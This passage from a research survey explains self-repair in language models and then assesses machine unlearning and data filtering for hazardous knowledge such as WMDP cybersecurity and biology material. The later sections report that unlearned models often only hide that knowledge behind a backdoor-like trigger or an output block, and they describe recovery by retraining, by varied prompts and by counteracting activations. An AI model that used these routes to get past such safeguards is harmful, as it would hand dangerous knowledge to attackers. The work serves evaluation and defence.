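McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads. They replaced a layer's output with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation), then measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

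For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, when attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 began to contribute far more, while the other attention layers barely changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which lower the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

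In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of its variance. Early layers, by contrast, had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later layers depend on what they compute. Direct effects would therefore have been a poor guide to which early layers the model needs.

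Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it can arise without this technique, although dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether the effect also occurs when a single head is missing and the text is ordinary. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its own training data and resample-ablated one head at a time. They repeated the test on other models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama. For each head they defined

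$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If nothing compensates, the two are equal and self-repair is zero.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every family of models the researchers tested. To avoid measuring noise, they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Ablating a repaired head usually still reduced performance by a small but noticeable amount.

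The averages hid large differences between tokens. The model might repair almost none of the effect of ablating a head on one token and more than all of it on the next, in which case the ablation raised the logit of the correct token. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not predict the loss at all. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple rules such as "late heads are repaired by 70%".

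### How the repair happens

Part of the repair comes from the rescaling at the end of the model. Let $S$ be the size of the residual stream before the ablation and $S'$ its size afterwards. If nothing else responds, the correct token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

The output of a head with a large direct effect usually points in the same direction as much of the residual stream, so removing the head makes the stream smaller. Because the model divides by the stream's size, every other contribution then grows. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio of the old size to the new, $S/S'$, is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which the rescaling raises to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has made up for 38% of the head's direct effect.

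On average, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they set negative shares to 0 and shares above 100% to 100%. They had expected nearly all self-repair to come from other heads and MLP layers. Rescaling enlarges what the other components already contribute, so it can restore part of a logit without restoring any of the information the head supplied. A small loss after ablation therefore does not always mean that another component carries the same signal.

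A second mechanism involves neurons that partly undo what an earlier head has written. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons are involved on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Some heads also undo what earlier heads have written, and part of the apparent backup behaviour in GPT-2 small comes from heads that suppress a name less once the name movers stop promoting it.

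Finally, a later head may start performing the ablated head's task. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can perform the same task, and that the first one to do it adds a signal to the residual stream that the task is complete. They tested this by feeding a head's output back into its own input. In GPT-2 medium, one head then contributed less, as if the signal had suppressed it. They also gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backup heads began copying names. The theory does not fit every head, since they informally observed that heads that simply attend to the previous token do not seem to be repaired.

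The table uses invented numbers to show how these mechanisms could combine when a head adds 2 units directly but ablating it lowers the total by only 0.5.

| Contribution to the correct token's logit | Intact model | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 2.0 | 0 |
| A backup head | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Erasing neurons | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Sum | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Logit after rescaling by 1.05 | not rescaled | 10.5 |

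The logit falls from 11.0 to 10.5, so $\Delta\text{logit}$ is −0.5. The head's direct effect falls from 2 to 0, so $\Delta DE$ is −2. Self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. The backup head, the erasing neurons and the rescaling each contribute 0.5.

The head's importance could reasonably be put at 2, 1.5 or 0.5. The head writes 2 units, but in the intact model the erasing neurons cancel 0.5 of them, so only 1.5 reach the output. Ablating the head lowers the output by 0.5. An engineer who wants to shrink the model by deleting this one head needs the last figure, but that figure is not evidence that the model hardly relies on what the head does.

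The mechanisms may also explain why repair is partial and noisy. Backup heads are not exact copies of the removed head, and some attend to the wrong name. Neurons that erase part of a head's output can restore only the part they were erasing. The rescaling depends on how the head's output aligns with the rest of the residual stream, which changes from token to token.

### What gradients miss

Ablating components one by one takes at least one run of the model for each. That is manageable for 144 heads, but GPT-2 small also has 36,864 neurons, and larger models have far more. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients. If a component's value is $a$ and its replacement would be $a'$, the estimated change in the output $L$ is

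$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The method is still in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a gradient-based system for tracing which neurons produce an output. But the formula assumes that the output changes linearly, and *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two situations in which the formula can give a needed component a score near zero.

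Saturation is one reason a gradient-based estimate can be too small. A head converts scores for earlier tokens into attention weights that add up to 1. With two tokens whose scores differ by $s$, the weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If $s = 8$, the weight is 0.9997 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.000335. Suppose an ablation changes $s$ to −8. The head's attention moves almost entirely to the other token, and the weight on the first falls by 0.999. The gradient-based estimate of that fall is 16 × 0.000335, or about 0.005, which is too small by a factor of nearly 200. Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps.

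The other is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 2 to the output directly and subtracts 1.9 through later components, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by only 5%, the estimate becomes 2 − 1.995 = 0.005, and the component drops out of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. Blocking the layer responsible for the cancellation gives an estimate of 2. If one of ten passes does this, the average is about 0.2, forty times the original estimate.

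That average marks the component as worth checking but does not estimate the total effect, which is still 0.1. The researchers can then ablate the highest-ranked components individually. They also give a sampling method that bounds the probability of having missed an important component.

These corrections bring gradient estimates closer to the results of ablating single components, so they share the weakness of those results. Suppose an output is the smaller of 1 and $x_1 + x_2$, and both inputs are 1. The sum is 2, so the gradient for each input is zero, and removing either input leaves the output at 1. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one input would not show that the output depends on having at least one of them.

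### Two sufficient causes

If two internal circuits can each produce the right answer, and both do, the answer is overdetermined, like the breaking of the bottle in Mueller's example of the two rocks. Under the common definition, an event would not have happened without its cause, so neither circuit counts as a cause of the answer.

Backup heads differ from the two rocks because, in the intact model, the name movers do most of the copying and the backup heads do little. The backup heads are closer to a second thrower who throws only if the first one misses, a situation philosophers call preemption. The difference matters for deciding which component was responsible for an answer, but less to a developer trying to remove an ability, because in both situations the ability survives the loss of one component.

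McGrath and colleagues suggest that Halpern's theory of actual causality may help to assign responsibility. The theory lets an investigator hold other parts of a system at the values they actually had. Holding the backup heads at their low level of activity while removing the name movers would show that the output depended on the name movers. This does not help when two circuits were both active, because the one held fixed still produces the right answer after the other is removed. In one version of Halpern's theory, only the two circuits together then count as a cause.

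Mueller adds that this kind of dependence is not always transitive. A head can affect a later head, and the later head can affect the output, even though ablating the first head leaves the output unchanged. A researcher who traces a model's mechanism link by link can therefore find a path whose start appears to have no effect on its end.

Repair in real models is usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some information. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, and that these will often stand out even when repair hides most of their effect. Ablation is less reliable for borderline cases. If a head has a direct effect of 2 and 75% of it is repaired, ablation measures an effect of only 0.5, so the head ranks below an unrepaired head with a direct effect of 0.6. A researcher who keeps only heads with a measured effect above 0.55 would discard the head with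 the larger direct effect.

### Removing components together

In the invented example above, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.5, and ablating the backup head alone lowers it by 0.1. If both are ablated, and the erasing neurons and the rescaling respond as before, the sum is 9.4 and the logit is 9.87. The logit has then fallen by 1.13, almost twice the 0.6 obtained by adding the two separate effects.

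Wang and colleagues saw a more extreme case in GPT-2 small. The model could still do the naming task well after they ablated any one MLP layer except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first.

It is hard to know which components to remove together. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets, and the neurons form about 680 million pairs. Even the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified have 67 million subsets. They wanted to check whether the circuit made up of these heads fully accounted for the task, meaning that it and the full model would still perform alike after losing the same heads. They could not test every subset, so they sampled subsets in three ways.

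Removing random subsets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, revealed only small differences between the circuit and the full model. A greedy search then built sets one head at a time, adding whichever head most widened the gap between the two. Some of these sets produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference of 3.56. So the model contained other ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked. The sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so a researcher would have been unlikely to guess them.

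The backup heads are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without them or the heads that suppress names. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so by that measure it was the better explanation. But when they ablated classes of heads, it no longer matched the full model because it couldn't compensate for the loss as the full model could.

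Joint removal can also mislead because an ablated model, like a shuffled row of data, may be in a state that no real input could produce, as Rushing and Nanda warn. After seeing the role of rescaling, they thought that much of self-repair could be a side effect of the ablation rather than, as they first assumed, a purpose-built way of coping with damage. For example, zeroing a head that contributes to the correct token's logit can change the size of the residual stream so much that the logit rises.

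They recommend avoiding zeros, holding the rescaling fixed, or changing only the path from one component to another. This reduces the problem, but removing more components generally takes the model further from its usual states, so a large drop after joint removal may come from general damage. General damage must have caused part of the drop when Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from Pythia, because the model then performed worse than a table of word frequencies. Researchers can test for general damage by removing an equal number of comparable components chosen at random, or by checking that the model can still do unrelated tasks. If only the tested ability disappears, general damage is a poor explanation.

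### Facts spread over many neurons

Most self-repair experiments have been on heads and layers in models that are small by current standards. Work from November 2026 on individual neurons suggests that contributions are also widely spread in newer models, but it does not measure whether one neuron takes over when another is removed.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. The group kept the most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and allowed the prediction loss to rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, to 21.5% in the largest, with 27 billion. But the larger model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. With that many at work on a single token, most of them can have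 only a small effect each. It would be wrong to conclude that the other 78.5% are useless, because the test chooses the neurons afresh for every token.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how models recall facts by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so we should expect a near-zero score for one neuron even when the model knows the fact well. The neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact, which makes neurons for related concepts a better starting point for joint removal than arbitrary sets.

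One neuron can also help a model recall several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes the token "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to say who wrote the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove the first fact would weaken the model's recall of the second, and might not remove either. Methods that retrain a model to forget have a related problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

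## Unlearned models: hazardous knowledge that standard tests no longer show

Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. People want it partly to protect privacy and copyright. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* notes that training text scraped from the internet often contains personal or copyrighted material, and that European data protection law lets people ask for their information to be removed. Another reason is safety, because a model trained on enough material about hacking or pathogens may help someone misuse that knowledge. Retraining the model without the material would be the surest remedy, but it costs too much to repeat for every request.

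Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define complete removal by asking what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and all the training text said so. After successful unlearning, nobody should be able to tell from a model's weights which of the two years it had learned. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure, the condition is

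$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

If both years are equally likely beforehand, the weights of a model that has learned the date contain one bit of information about it, and unlearning must remove that bit. Measuring this directly would require training many models on altered histories, so researchers usually look at the model's answers instead.

### Methods and question sets

*K-Bench* (2026) divides unlearning methods into weight-based methods, which change the model itself, and inference-time methods, which intervene while it runs. The simplest weight-based method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less probable. NPO and SimNPO penalise the unwanted answers in a more controlled way, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives. RMU changes the model's internal activations on hazardous text and is designed to leave them unchanged on other text. Weight-based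 methods can damage the model's general abilities. Inference-time methods, such as altering the input or the activations, do less damage, but they leave the weights unchanged, so the knowledge may still be in them.

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge, so a model that can't answer them should also be less useful to an attacker. The developer trains the model to forget a collection of texts on the subject, then tests it on the questions. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. If the model's score falls from well above 25% to about 25%, and it still does well on other subjects, it appears to have lost the knowledge.

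The cybersecurity part has 1,987 questions, enough to keep the margin of error to about two percentage points. The trouble is that ignorance is only one way to get a score of 25%. Suppose a model has learned the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, that this knowledge determines the letter it chooses with probability $e$, and that it guesses the rest of the time. Its accuracy is

$$0.25 + 0.75\,k\,e$$

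With $k = 0.4$ and $e = 1$, the model scores 55%. The score falls to 26.5% if unlearning cuts $k$ to 0.02, and also if unlearning leaves $k$ at 0.4 but cuts $e$ to 0.05. In both cases the knowledge adds only 1.5 points to the score, although in the second case the model still has all of it.

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds that multiple-choice scores may not reflect what a model writes when it answers freely. Someone seeking help with an attack would probably ask an open-ended question.

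### Retraining on some facts and testing others

One way to look for hidden knowledge is to retrain the unlearned model on the facts it was supposed to forget and see how quickly it recovers them. A fast recovery suggests that the facts were still there. But retraining also teaches the model those facts, so it is hard to say how fast the recovery must be to show that the model isn't just learning them anew.

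Deeb and Roger avoided this by having a model unlearn 785 facts, retraining it on 628 of them, and testing it only on the other 157. They chose independent facts, so learning the year of one event, for instance, should not reveal the year of another. If the retrained model gets the 157 right, the retraining cannot have taught it those answers, so they must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

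This works because unlearning may affect the facts together, even though they are independent. If unlearning has given the model a general tendency to answer badly on a topic, retraining on some of the facts can weaken that tendency for all of them.

The test would show very little if the retraining facts were not independent of the test questions. Suppose the retraining facts include the year a treaty was signed, and a test question asks when it came into force, which was a few months later. After retraining, a model that had never read about the treaty could make a good guess. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects more generally that unlearning tests often put new information into the model, so nobody can tell it apart from what the model already had. Several WMDP questions often drew on the same piece of information, so Deeb and Roger filtered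 the dataset before using it.

The test mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The model had to unlearn the dates of twentieth-century events, facts from school and university subjects, and the filtered WMDP questions. The three unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent that also trains on material to be kept. The main comparison allowed unlearning to lower accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

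The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 test facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the main training stage, which uses large amounts of text, the rate was at least 88% with every method.

The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scores 70% after retraining, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scores 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge had survived even after correcting for guessing.

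Deeb and Roger increased the strength of unlearning with RMU until accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain had also dropped to 25%. This left the model of little use for anything, but retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the historical dates.

The researchers also tested whether their method would detect knowledge that was certainly present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the dates were unchanged. Accuracy on the birthdays was 98% before unlearning. Afterwards, it was 35% on the birthdays the model was meant to forget and 82% on the others. Retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%.

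As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its best accuracy on the test birthdays was 31.2%, a little better than guessing, so retraining on one set of random dates teaches a model almost nothing about another.

The one result that looks like real removal also came from invented birthdays. When the model had learned them in fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) instead of in pretraining, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for hazardous knowledge, which models usually pick up in pretraining.

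A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge was hidden, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is gone. If unlearning suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also covers only facts. A skill such as coding does not divide into independent pieces, so there is no obvious way to retrain on half of it and test the rest.

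A probe would have made the unlearning look more successful. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, although people can still extract the supposedly forgotten information from those models. If unlearning has disrupted the activations that a probe reads, the probe fails even if the weights still contain the information.

### Ranking whole answers

Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap, who found that most unlearning methods appear to hide knowledge, tested public models that other researchers had trained to forget the WMDP cybersecurity material. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that they tested 23 unlearned models and that some scored close to 25% on the usual test.

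The researchers then scored the same questions differently. Instead of asking for a letter, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, that probability is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the right answer is C. An unlearned model might give the letters A to D probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.25, and so choose A. But it might also give the text of answer C a probability of 0.004 and the text of each other answer 0.001 or less. The model gets the question wrong on the letter test, but ranking the answers by the probability of their text still puts the right one first.

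In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. For those models, a low score on the letter test was poor evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

"Most" leaves room for some of the knowledge to have been lost, and some of the successes may not reflect knowledge of hacking. A model can give the right answer the highest probability because it is better phrased or more specific than the wrong ones. The questions the original model got right probably include some like this, so a model that never learned the material might also score above 25% on them. The proper comparison is with such a model, and developers have since built some by filtering the training data.

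Unlearning may not have removed the knowledge from the remaining nine models either. If it disrupts a model's calculations whenever the model processes text about cybersecurity, the model will rank answers badly even if it still has the knowledge.

By comparing neurons before and after unlearning, Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which the methods lowered the scores.

- **A trigger.** Cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance that spoils the model's internal calculations. On other subjects, the model works normally. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, which is a behaviour that training has tied to a particular kind of input. According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test were of this type.
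- **A block near the output.** The model seems to arrive at the right answer in its middle layers, and the last layers then push the answer down. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to withstand later retraining, worked this way.

Neither kind of hiding involves an intention to deceive. Training rewarded lower scores on the unwanted material, and adding a disturbance or a block was enough to lower them.

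A trigger of this kind is hard to find with importance scores averaged over ordinary text. Its neurons do almost nothing until the subject comes up, much like the component that mattered for one input in 10,000. In a model with a block near the output, the neurons that store a fact can also have a low score because later layers cancel their contribution. An auditor could then mistake the effect of the block for missing knowledge.

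Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, found more direct evidence that switching off the right components need not remove an answer. They looked for features inside a model that responded to biology and tried to use them to unlearn WMDP biology questions. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, but pushing them to negative values made the model fail some of the questions. So the features could affect the answers, even though setting them to zero suggested otherwise. Using several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

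The choice of components to train also affects how long unlearning lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports stark differences in robustness depending on how researchers chose those components. Ranking components by importance can therefore lead a developer to edit parts of the model that change its current output without removing the underlying knowledge.

### Two hundred fictional authors

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared six unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 3B. The model had to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 fictional authors in TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each author. Because these authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from the training done for the study.

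The benchmark's main score, Forget Quality, compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the authors to be kept, based on the probabilities each model assigns to right and wrong answers. A score near 1 means that a statistical test detects no difference between the two models on the forgotten authors.

The researchers then asked about the two forgotten authors again, using prompts that a second model had written and revised to draw out the answers. Asking 40 questions in eight prompt styles gave 320 responses per method. A third model scored how much of the true answer each response contained, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

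| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors | Forget Quality, 20 authors | Leakage, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |

SPUL and ICUL, which work through the prompt without changing the weights, did so badly on the benchmark that the researchers saw no point in testing them for leaks. The four methods that change the model scored much better, but they lowered leakage by only 3 to 15 percentage points. SimNPO had an almost perfect benchmark score but leaked on three-quarters of the attempts.

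This is partly because Forget Quality is a p-value. A high value means that the test found no difference between the models, but with only 40 questions it can easily miss a moderate one. Here too, people read a measured difference near zero as proof that there is no difference.

The leakage rates are also uncertain because the automatic judge makes mistakes. The researchers had a person check ten responses, and the judge was right about seven. It missed one real leak and counted two plausible but false answers as leaks. Such false alarms would also occur with a model that had never seen the authors, so even that model's measured leakage rate would probably be above zero.

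Some answers are also easy to guess. In the researchers' main example, the model trained with SimNPO correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The surname means "the Kuwaiti", so a model that had forgotten everything about him might produce the same answer. Running the leakage test on a model trained without the two authors would show how many leaks are guesses. The original model reached only 87.5%, so the finding that unlearning made a small difference is more reliable than the individual percentages.

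Multiple-choice prompts produced the fewest leaks with every method, between 45% and 70%, compared with 60% to 95% for the other seven question styles. This is another reason not to rely on a multiple-choice test alone to check whether a model has forgotten something.

A developer who had tested the model only with translated questions might have concluded that its knowledge of the authors was gone. When the researchers translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly, only 33 of 1,116 responses (about 3%) leaked. They measured these leaks by word overlap and not with the judge, so the two rates are not directly comparable. A small model may also answer less well in Hindi or Japanese.

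### How unrelated training brings knowledge back

In their test, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on facts of the same kind as the hidden ones. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* had reported that training on unrelated material can also undo unlearning in language models. The reason is hard to see in a model with billions of weights, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied networks small enough to interpret.

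Their networks have two layers and learn a logical formula, such as "yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on, or if inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". Each group of inputs is a clause, which the researchers treat as a piece of knowledge. They can see in the weights which neurons detect which clause. They made the networks completely unlearn one clause but still recognise the others, then trained them further.

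They compared three methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the unwanted clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the unwanted clause. The table shows how far the weights for that clause had moved from their original pattern (0 is identical, 1 is unrelated) and how often the clause came back within 60 rounds of training on the other clauses alone.

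| Method | Distance from original pattern | Clause came back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% of runs |

With gradient ascent and the task vector, the network no longer recognised the clause, but the weights that had encoded it were almost unchanged. An output test would have scored all three networks zero.

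Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the recovery. Unlearning might be so shallow that any small change to the weights undoes it, or the clauses might share features, so that training on one repairs part of another.

An example with invented numbers shows how a shared weight could do this. Suppose a network's score for concept A is $s + a$ and its score for concept B is $s + b$, where $s$ is the shared weight, and the network recognises a concept if its score is at least 1.2. All three weights start at 1, so both scores are 2. Unlearning A lowers $s$ and $a$ to 0.5 each. A's score falls to 1 and B's to 1.5, so the network still recognises B but not A. The network is then trained on B alone until B's score is 2 again. Since $s$ and $b$ contribute equally to that score, each rises by 0.25. A's score becomes $0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25$, so the network recognises A again, although the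 retraining included no examples of A.

To decide between the explanations, the researchers measured how much of each change during retraining lay along the line of the original unlearning change. The share was above 0.9 in every condition. A random change to a clause's four weights would average about 0.42, so random drift is a poor explanation. Because the measure ignores direction, a network moving further from its original state would also score highly, but the clause would then be unlikely to return. The results support the shared-features account but do not prove it, and two-layer networks may not behave like language models.

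The distilled networks are the exception. They did not learn the clause even when further training included examples of it along with all the others, although they did learn it when trained on that clause alone. Distillation builds new weights that never encoded the clause, so there was nothing to repair. In this respect, it is more like leaving material out of the training data than editing a finished model.

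### Image generators

Researchers have found similar problems in models that make pictures from text. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) studied nine methods for erasing concepts such as churches, nudity and the style of Van Gogh. These models turn random noise into a picture, and the erased models could still produce pictures of the erased concepts when given suitable noise. But the researchers worked out that noise from the picture they wanted, so some of the information may have come from the picture. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on 13 concepts by changing activations inside the erased model. Objects and nudity often came back. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters did not, although Seurat's style came back with most of the methods. Comparable random changes rarely had any effect.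 But Shi and colleagues derived their changes from the original model, and they acknowledge that the erased model may have built the concept from what they supplied. A concept's return under these conditions therefore does not prove that the model had kept it, and if a concept fails to return, the researchers may simply have tried the wrong change.

### Hidden, partly removed and re-inferred

A correct answer from an unlearned model can have different causes, and they call for different remedies.

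Knowledge is hidden if it is still in the weights but no longer appears in the model's output on ordinary tests. The pretrained facts in Deeb and Roger's experiments were mostly hidden in this sense. More unlearning training of the same kind may only hide them better.

Knowledge is partly removed if some of it can't be recovered. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes an apparent example. RMU works mainly by adding a large amount of meaningless activity to the model's residual stream when it processes hazardous text. After counteracting this activity, the researchers recovered much of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. The rest may be gone, or a better method might recover it. A developer can report such a result as a range, with the share recovered so far as the lower limit on what remains.

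A model re-infers knowledge when it works it out from other things it knows. Suppose a model's weights no longer store which country a scientist comes from, but the model still knows the town where she grew up and which country that town is in. It can still answer correctly. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this on large encyclopedic datasets in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They found that related facts, including ones the model is not very confident about, can make unlearning much less effective even when the target fact appears to be gone. These facts are proxies for the erased one, just as a women's college is a proxy for gender.

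Deeb and Roger's definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, so it excludes cases where a model works out a removed fact from related ones. That makes their test cleaner, but a developer worried about misuse cannot exclude these cases, because an attacker does not care whether the model remembered an answer or worked it out. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the related facts too, many of which are harmless and useful. Linear concept erasure had the same problem with biographies, where removing gender also removed information about people's jobs.

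Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the material helps separate these causes. If both answer a question correctly, the answer can probably be inferred from other knowledge or easily guessed. If only the unlearned model does, it has probably kept the fact.

### Unlearning as a barrier

Unlearning that only hides knowledge may still be worthwhile. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not strictly require full removal, because it may be enough to make the information hard to reach. If unlearning means that an attacker needs skill, time and computing power instead of a single question, it will stop many of the people who might have asked.

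The risk from retraining depends on who can access the weights. When a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders can't retrain it unless the company offers that service or somebody steals the weights. The 88% recovery rate is then less alarming than for a model that anyone can download. The leaks that Gupta and colleagues found are a problem in both cases, since prompts alone were enough to produce them.

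The protection is also only as strong as its resistance to the easiest attack. If one route to the knowledge takes an attacker a thousand hours and another takes ten, the protection delays the attacker by only ten hours, and making the longer route harder adds nothing. An average over many attacks can hide how well the easiest one works. RMU leaked 70% of the time on multiple-choice prompts and 95% on another style, and a determined attacker would use whichever worked best. For accidental disclosure, such as a customer service bot mentioning someone's address, the average over ordinary conversations is more useful, and blocking the answer near the output may be enough.

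The problem with relying on a barrier is that nobody knows how hard it is to get past. Deeb and Roger point out that researchers have tended to overestimate how well models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, because they can try only some of the possible attacks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who can inspect the weights and adapt to the method used, and that one is needed before unlearning can be treated as a credible security measure. Deeb and Roger also ask researchers who propose a method to state whether it is meant to remove information or make it harder to reach, because a developer who claims only a barrier has to show how much effort it takes to get past it, which a score of 25% on WMDP does not measure.

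## Filtered training data: what a model infers about topics it was not shown

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge, whereas in filtering the developer removes documents on a hazardous subject from the training data before the model is trained. Filtering is remove-and-retrain applied to documents on a very large scale, and the same doubt applies, because the remaining documents may carry the same signal.

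### A model that never read the papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some learned from unfiltered text, and others from text without material related to biological weapons. The filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist holds 6,178 technical terms, which another language model drew from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
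2. A classifier reads each document that the blocklist has flagged and decides whether to discard it.

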